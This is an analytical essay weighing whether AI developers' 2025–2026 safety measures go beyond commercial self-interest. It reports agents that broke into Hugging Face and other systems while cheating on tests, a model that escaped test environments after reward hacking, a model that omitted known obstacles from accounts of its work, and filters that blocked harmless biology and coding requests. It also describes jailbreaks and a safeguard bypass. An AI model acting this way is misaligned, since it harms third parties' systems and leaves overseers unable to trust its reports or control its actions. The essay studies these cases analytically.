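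Even a demanding buyer may not pay to protect third parties, such as a neighbour whom the model falsely describes as a convicted criminal. Developers would do some of the work needed to prevent this anyway, to avoid lawsuits, so that work is part of the baseline. A developer that did more than its lawyers advised could still earn credit for reducing hallucination under the counterfactual criterion.

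### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval can help create sycophancy. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In April 2025, the company updated one of these models, GPT-4o. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

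OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company promised to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities.

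The longer account, from May 2, describes the decision to launch. The thumbs-up signal and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

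A company that cared only about pleasing its customers could have made the same choice, because the best available evidence of what they liked favoured the update. It would probably have withdrawn the update too, because of the public criticism and because a chatbot known for flattery is embarrassing to sell. OpenAI may also have been sincerely worried about users' mental health, which it discusses in the longer account. Whatever its motive, fixing flattery blatant enough to make the news belongs to the baseline. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI afterwards promised to add to its launch process perhaps belong there too, since a second episode would have been harder to excuse.

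### Do users prefer flattery?

A chatbot can take the user's side too often while being much less obvious about it than the withdrawn update was. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from several developers on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The test material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

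Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people respond. In one, 804 participants imagined being a person in a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. Afterwards, participants rated the model, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

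The table gives the difference that supportive replies made, compared with critical ones:

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
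| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The flattery made people less willing to mend a relationship and more willing to use the product again. It also harmed people outside the conversation, such as a friend or relative who might be waiting for an apology.

The participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as others used such words for the critical one. Hallucination is easier to detect, because a lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. Someone who receives unearned praise has nothing so simple to check. Customers who mistake flattery for good judgement are unlikely to demand that a company fix it.

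The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

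The experiments leave some doubt about how strong the preference is. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering model with one that disapproved of the participant, and people unsurprisingly liked the disapproving model less. There was no neutral comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also only reported how likely they were to use the model again, and nobody measured whether they did.

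In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) offered a fairer choice by having 500 people talk briefly to a flattering model, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without labels and in random order. Asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging model were more likely to praise its objective advice. The other 45.4% chose one of the two less flattering models, so a company could find plenty of customers for one, though not a majority in this group.

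OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction seems to depend on users eventually tiring of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this idea for three weeks with 1,364 people. Some formed a comparison group without AI, and the others discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day. People with the flattering model consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral model did, and felt more understood as the weeks passed. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Because the researchers scheduled the conversations, the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back on their own.

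Naveed and Fain studied how much flattery a commercial developer would want. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. All four answered between 53% and 55% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. By the end, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%.

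They then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about political questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. It averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Participants were also less satisfied with it than with any of the others. But neither flattering version did better than the ordinary one by a statistically significant margin.

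If these results hold more widely, a developer has little reason to make an ordinary model more flattering, and may lose users' approval by making it much less flattering. A company that followed its user ratings would leave the model about as flattering as it was, even though the model often gave in to users who were wrong.

However, the accurate version may have lost points because of its tone. The instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. They also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer. If tone was the problem, a developer could profit from learning how to make its model disagree politely, and research on that would belong to the baseline.

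Other evidence suggests that the pressure towards flattery is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between AI replies. On average, people somewhat preferred the more validating reply, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Training on such ratings therefore partly teaches a model to agree with people when they are right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless once it would validate any position, and others who felt that validation had helped their mental health.

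### Who would pay for less flattery

Some customers lose money when a model agrees with them too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot to help them work out a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary chatbot and one instructed to supply examples that fitted the user's current theory both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers, to a similar degree. People who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule encountered numbers that contradicted their expectations.

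A sycophantic chatbot can mislead someone without stating anything false. Every example it gives may be correct, but it may leave out the one that would have exposed a mistake. A company that uses AI to analyse sales figures or judge an investment has a strong interest in avoiding this. It would also want a model that reviews computer code or checks a contract to keep a correct answer when an employee argues. For buyers like these, reducing sycophancy is mostly a matter of accuracy, and much of that work belongs to the commercial baseline.

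The baseline may be lower than the company's interests suggest, because the person who pays for a workplace model often isn't the one who uses it. A finance director wants the model to find the flaw in a forecast, while the analyst who wrote it may prefer praise. If the company chooses a model by asking employees which they like, it could choose the one the analyst prefers. A company that tests models on forecasts with known mistakes would give developers a better signal.

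Consumers who want personal advice give a developer much less reason to reduce sycophancy. The baseline covers flattery blatant enough to cause a scandal and, because of the wrongful-death lawsuits, probably some protection for users in crisis. Most of the behaviour Cheng and colleagues measured is milder. A user who decides not to apologise to a friend is unlikely to sue, and the friend will probably never learn that a chatbot was involved.

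Work on this milder flattery is the most likely to be additional, especially when it makes users like the product less. Letting users choose a personality would not be enough alone, because many would choose the flattering one. The developer would have to make its default model more willing to disagree, and keep it that way even if its ratings fall.

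## Jailbreak resistance and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Hallucination and sycophancy are unintended, but people can also make a model misbehave on purpose. How much a developer gains by preventing this depends on whom the attacker is trying to harm. Prompt injections usually harm the customer, as when a company's email assistant forwards confidential accounts to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the customer, and third parties are at risk.

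### Who would pay for resistance

A business can't safely let an agent read email, web pages or other people's code if that text can take control of the agent. Resistance to prompt injection therefore makes agents easier to sell, and developers can measure and advertise it. Digital Applied's (2026) guide for engineering teams cites the relevant scores from Claude Fable 5's system card, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model. Attacks on Fable 5 during coding work succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

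Work on prompt injection belongs almost entirely to the commercial baseline, even though preventing these attacks also protects third parties, such as patients whose records a hijacked hospital assistant might leak. The hospital would have to answer to those patients and to its regulator, so it has good reason to pay for the protection itself.

Some customers will pay for jailbreak resistance too. A bank doesn't want visitors to trick its website chatbot into promising free loans and then post screenshots. But the bank mostly fears embarrassment, and few of its visitors will ask about pathogens. When people use a general-purpose model directly, none of them benefits from its refusal to help with a biological or cyber attack. Vaccine researchers and security engineers may even be worse off, because their honest questions resemble dangerous ones. The developer's selfish reasons for making the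 model refuse are therefore mostly concerns about lawsuits, governments and its reputation.

### What makes a model hard to jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. The institute is a government body whose experts try to break the safeguards on frontier models. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack against the first model. The second model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked across a range of harmful requests, and both obtained answers about biological misuse.

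This comparison covers two models and one kind of misuse, and the institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, calls attack time a pretty rough measure. Even so, he says in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take seven hours to jailbreak.

Davies attributes the 40-fold change mainly to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers or extra training, and much less to models becoming more capable. Part of his evidence is a public competition in which people attacked many models. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on a standard capability test and found an R² of 0.097, so a straight line through the data would explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models tended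 to be slightly more robust, but the difference was far smaller than 40-fold.

Greater capability alone apparently doesn't make models better at resisting jailbreaks, so developers don't get that resistance as a by-product of making a better product. Somebody at the company has to ask for the funding, and somebody else has to approve it. Strong jailbreak resistance is therefore better evidence about a company's choices than, say, a model's ability to count the letters in a word, though it doesn't show why the company made those choices.

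The protection is also uneven. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute suggests that developers can more easily defend against misuse in areas with few harmless uses. Few paying customers need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but many need help finding flaws in software. A company would therefore start with biology whether it wanted to prevent the worst disasters or to inconvenience as few customers as possible.

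Differences between companies are a little more revealing. Davies says that some recent models from different developers took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. If commercial pressure alone set the level of protection, one might expect rivals selling similar products to have more similar levels. But they could still differ for selfish reasons, because a company that sells to banks and governments has more to lose from a scandal than one whose users want fewer restrictions.

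### What classifiers cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic's classifiers, one such defence, added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far more. Sharma and colleagues did the work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, but they also considered the system usable only if it had low running costs and few wrongful refusals.

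A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that those costs had limited how far the company could deploy the earlier system. Their replacement flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, when they tried it out in the background of the live product. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a stronger classifier that the team had built along the way, which in turn cost about 50% more than the older kind of system. If the older kind still added 23.7%, the new one would add roughly:

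23.7% × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9%

This estimate is rough because the models and the classifiers both changed between the two papers, but the reduction is clearly large. On a service that handled a billion requests a month, the 2025 classifiers would have caused about 3.8 million extra refusals, while the new ones would flag about 500,000 requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, but because nearly all users are harmless, even a fairly accurate classifier will interrupt many people who had a good reason to ask.

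Once a developer has decided to run a classifier, it has an obvious commercial reason to make it cheaper and more precise, so research on this belongs to the baseline. The research may still greatly benefit third parties, because a developer that can block dangerous requests cheaply may choose to block more of them, just as the invented company spent more on safety once each dollar achieved more.

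### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. What made Fable 5 fit for general sale, in Anthropic's view, was a set of safeguards that affected different customers in different ways:

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | Whom it inconveniences |
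|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifier | Owners of computer systems | Programmers and security staff |
| Biology and chemistry classifier | The general public | Scientists and drug companies |
| Classifier against copying the model | Anthropic, and the public if copies would lack safeguards | Rival developers |
| Limits on help with building frontier models | Anthropic, and the public if slower progress is safer | AI researchers |
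| Storing all traffic for 30 days | The public, and customers with stolen passwords | Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses |

When one of the three classifiers detected a risky request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the classifier paper. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

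The 5% is also an average over different kinds of customers. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit a novel might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would trigger them constantly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered them "sometimes comically" broad, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a biologist who kept getting answers from Opus had little reason to pay for it. Anthropic planned to give some vetted researchers a version without the biology filters, which would recover some of those sales.

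Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the cybersecurity classifier stopped so much harmless work because the company had deliberately set it to block requests that were probably benign but had a small chance of being harmful. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. In the month before the release, Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. The reassigned staff could otherwise have improved the product in ways that customers would have noticed.

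Not every blocked request counts as a sacrifice, though. In April, Anthropic had judged an earlier model of this class too dangerous for general release. With the new safeguards, it could sell nearly the same capabilities to everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* presents the launch as an answer to investors who wondered how the company would make money from such models. The launch came just after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale. If the only realistic alternative was to keep the model off the market, the classifiers brought in far more money than they cost.

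Anthropic also wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it could do so safely, even if the safeguards were too broad. A more patient company might have spent another few months narrowing the biology filter and lost those months of sales. So some of the annoyance to biologists resulted from Anthropic's decision to launch early.

### Thirty days of stored data

A classifier that checks each exchange separately can miss abuse that is visible only across many sessions. Anthropic therefore required 30-day storage of all customer inputs to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and all the models' outputs. The rule applied even to businesses that had been using Anthropic's models on the promise that it would store nothing. The company said it would not train models on the data, would log any human access, and would delete almost all of it after 30 days.

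This is the safeguard that Anthropic most clearly expected to lose money on. The company acknowledged at the time that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not adopt it. In August, OpenAI announced its own option to store nothing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

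Many of the customers who objected did not dispute the purpose. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that regulated businesses understood the security argument but could not use the models, because letting Anthropic hold their data would have required them to notify their own clients, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised another concern for business buyers, that data stored for safety monitoring might become visible to the government.

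Anthropic discussed the retention problem again in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Mowshowitz connects that passage with a third quarter in which the company struggled against OpenAI and others, which suggests that some customers had left. The size of the loss is hard to judge because revenue still grew by 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz also blames the slowdown on unpopular Anthropic models and an impressive one from OpenAI.

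By then, Anthropic had already begun to retreat by releasing Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper than Fable 5, better at many tasks, and not subject to data retention. Perhaps Opus 5 was less dangerous in the fields that worried the company, or perhaps the company was responding to the complaints.

In September, the company announced a new system for Fable and Mythos customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented it as a way to match the privacy of zero retention while still policing misuse. An early version followed in late November, a few days after the share sale. Businesses must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer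 receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic learns only that there was an alert.

More than 100 customers helped to design the system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The system suits banks because they want to know if a thief is using their password or an employee is planning an attack. It protects less when the business itself is the attacker, because the detailed warning then goes to the people misusing the model. A developer worried mainly about third parties would presumably hesitate to accept that weakness for customers it knew little about, but might accept it for a large bank.

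Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* offers a less flattering explanation for the original rule. It argues that records of how businesses use AI are extremely valuable for training, and predicts that Anthropic would start using them if customers accepted the policy. Customers did not accept it, so nobody can test the prediction. But if Anthropic had mainly wanted the data, it would have had little reason to spend months building a system that keeps the data from Anthropic, unless it had concluded that the customers were worth more.

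### The hidden downgrade

The safeguard that caused the most anger was disclosed in the original system card. Fable 5 would perform worse on some requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, and users would not find out when this was happening. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

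Anthropic's stated reason for the hidden limits was that Fable 5 might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it expected the limits to stop the people most willing to break that rule.

AI researchers objected as soon as they found the passage. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed almost the opposite policy. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

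On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic gave up the secrecy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 would now pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and inform the user, as it already did for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic rewrote the system card to match.

Only a few organisations would have received a weakened answer, but the policy gave every customer a reason to doubt the product. A programmer who got poor code from Fable 5 could no longer be sure whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after their contract dispute. Stratechery argued that the hidden downgrade confirmed some of the worst fears of Anthropic's critics, because the company had shown it could quietly alter a model to suit its own policies.

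The limits themselves count for little under the counterfactual criterion, because a developer with no concern for the public would also refuse to help rivals build competing products. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such bans are standard in the industry. Stratechery considers the company's belief in its safety mission sincere, but notes that the resulting policies are often good for business too. Keeping the limits secret is harder to explain as self-interest, because it so badly damaged customers' trust. But the secrecy was plainly a miscalculation, and a selfish company that wanted to stop rivals from working around the limits could have made the same mistake.

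### The suspension

On Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

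The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Amazon's method was much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

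Anthropic tested weaker models and reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had only reached into the safety margin, where the classifier blocks work that is probably harmless. Anthropic badly wanted its product back on sale when it gave this account, but it also reported that the government's own testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

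Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposal, a jailbreak would score higher if it let attackers do much more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find.

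If Anthropic's analysis was right, the new classifier made almost nobody safer, because an attacker could have used one of the weaker models. It made Fable 5 slightly worse for programmers. Its main benefit was that the government let the company sell the model again, and any developer in that position would have built it. The case for calling the severity scale additional is stronger, since rivals and their users could benefit from it too, although Anthropic also stands to gain if governments learn to treat minor jailbreaks as minor.

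### A cost borne for others, or insurance

The suspension shows how expensive weak safeguards can be for a developer, even when nobody has suffered any harm. A selfish company would therefore treat some safeguards as insurance. It would pay for one if:

reduction in the chance of a loss × size of the loss > cost of the safeguard

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion when it launched Fable 5, and the company was preparing a huge share sale, so it clearly had a lot of money at stake. Suppose a serious attack or a long ban would have cut that value by 1%, or $9.65 billion, and a wider safety margin cost $100 million a year in computing and lost sales. The margin would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a loss by just over one percentage point. The loss and the cost are invented for illustration.

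Anthropic's executives also had some warning that the government might act, though they may not have foreseen a ban on foreign users. By the end of June, the company had worked with officials for about ten weeks on the approach behind a presidential order on AI security, which came out a week before the launch. Most of the effort to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons was probably worth its cost to the company, so it belongs to the baseline.

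Insurance stops short of full protection because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an engineered pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and a better biology filter would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The filter would be worth $1 billion a year to society. Even if the pandemic were certain to bankrupt Anthropic, the filter would save its shareholders only about $97 million a year on average. If the filter cost $300 million a year, its benefit to society would exceed its cost, but the company would lose money on it. The company's expected savings would be even smaller if investigators might never discover which model the attackers had used.

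Biology is therefore where a developer has the most room to do more for safety than its own interests require, and the very broad filter on Fable 5 may be an example. But the filter was broad partly because Anthropic was in a hurry, and outsiders don't know what it cost or how much risk it removed.

The original retention rule is a stronger candidate. Anthropic predicted that the rule would hurt its business, and OpenAI, which faced similar laws and sold to many of the same businesses, decided it could do without one. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI may have had other ways to detect misuse or seen a chance to take customers from a rival. Anthropic could also have seen the rule as insurance and overestimated the danger. Still, if Anthropic had cared only about profit, it would more likely have consulted the banks first and started with something like the system it released in November.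 If that is right, the company can claim credit for five to six months of monitoring that many of its customers did not want.

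## Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, whereas a jailbreak requires someone who wants the model to misbehave. Safety failures suddenly became expensive for both companies, so the following months are a natural test of how a developer's safety effort responds to its own interests.

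### Why customers need an agent to obey

A chatbot's user reads its answer, but someone who gives an agent a day of programming sees very little of the work and relies on the agent's own account of it. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a shop's payment software, and the automated tests keep failing. The agent could fix the fault, or it could rewrite the tests so that they always pass and report that the job is done. The user may then discover the fault only when the shop charges customers twice.

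An agent that sometimes fakes its work is worth much less, because the customer has to check everything. If a job takes a programmer eight hours and checking an honest agent's work takes one, the agent saves her seven hours. If she has to search every line for fakery and that takes six hours, it saves her two. An agent that enters systems it has no permission to use can be worse than useless, since the customer may be held responsible for the damage. OpenAI therefore tests for these faults as well as for hallucination, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding, obeying restrictions, and misbehaviour in realistic work settings.

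Customers also dislike an agent that gives up at the first difficulty. But a developer that trains its agents to persist may end up with one that tries to get around restrictions as it would any other difficulty.

Faked tests and break-ins can have the same cause. If a model can earn its reward by cheating, reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it was also willing to advise on building bioweapons. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly.

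Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. But a developer that removes flawed training tasks because its coding agent keeps faking results also protects strangers to some extent, and most of that work belongs to the commercial baseline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Starting on July 11, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

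Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the breach and, on July 16, the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests, and it announced this the next day. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

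OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, separately investigated the models' behaviour with Redwood Research. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered.

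OpenAI's protections were strongest in the products its customers used. In later tests, its ChatGPT setup cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the models in the tests that led to the break-in. It estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had to reduce some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it could probably have monitored them without affecting the results.

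Anthropic had a similar gap. The three incidents it reported on July 30 happened in an outside company's test environment, where Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence. Its earlier security drive had covered its own systems and customer data but not tests of this kind. A developer that spends on safety only to protect its business might well leave such a gap, because the people most at risk are third parties. The gap could also have come from an honest misjudgement of where the danger lay.

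### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume separately. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

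Self-interest alone would have given OpenAI good reasons to do most of this. Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but the incident was likely to raise questions about liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Congress, Rep. Lieu's office was publicising an AI Kill Switch Act. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Customers such as banks might hesitate to buy it from a company whose own agents had broken into another company's servers.

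The incident was not the only reason for the slowdown, so the natural test is less clean. On August 7, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had no part in the break-in, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. By then, a selfish company would also have wanted to avoid breaking a public promise while officials were watching. The promise may have been additional when OpenAI made it, though keeping it required little while such models were years away.

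Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she wanted companies to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people, since a forced pause can do that as well as a voluntary one, though only a voluntary pause could earn credit under the counterfactual criterion.

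The second pause looks more generous at first, because OpenAI's response was large for a conversation with a chatbot. On September 20, an agent in a training run that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then halted training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

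But OpenAI had many other worries by then. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other systems that its agents had broken into or targeted, including Australia's public health insurance system and websites of two American government agencies. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A company that feared such an order might prefer to stop voluntarily for 11 days.

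### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less likely to abandon a difficult task, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that balancing persistence and restraint was still hard (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

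These are faults that a business customer would complain about. Withholding the model also cost OpenAI only the extra sales that a better model would have brought, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on November 17, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) added that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a scandal about an agent that lied to its users would have come at a bad time.

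OpenAI could have sold GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning, and a company in more of a hurry might have done so, so some of the delay may be additional. But the replacement is not evidence that OpenAI had set a standard far above what customers would accept. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting. Outsiders can't compare 6.1 with 6.2 directly, and the fault may have shrunk a great deal between them. Even so, OpenAI released a model that was worse in this respect than the one already on sale.

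### Anthropic's pauses and its 150 engineers

After its incidents, Anthropic also paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In the meantime it built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so self-interest explains its pauses at least as easily as it explains OpenAI's.

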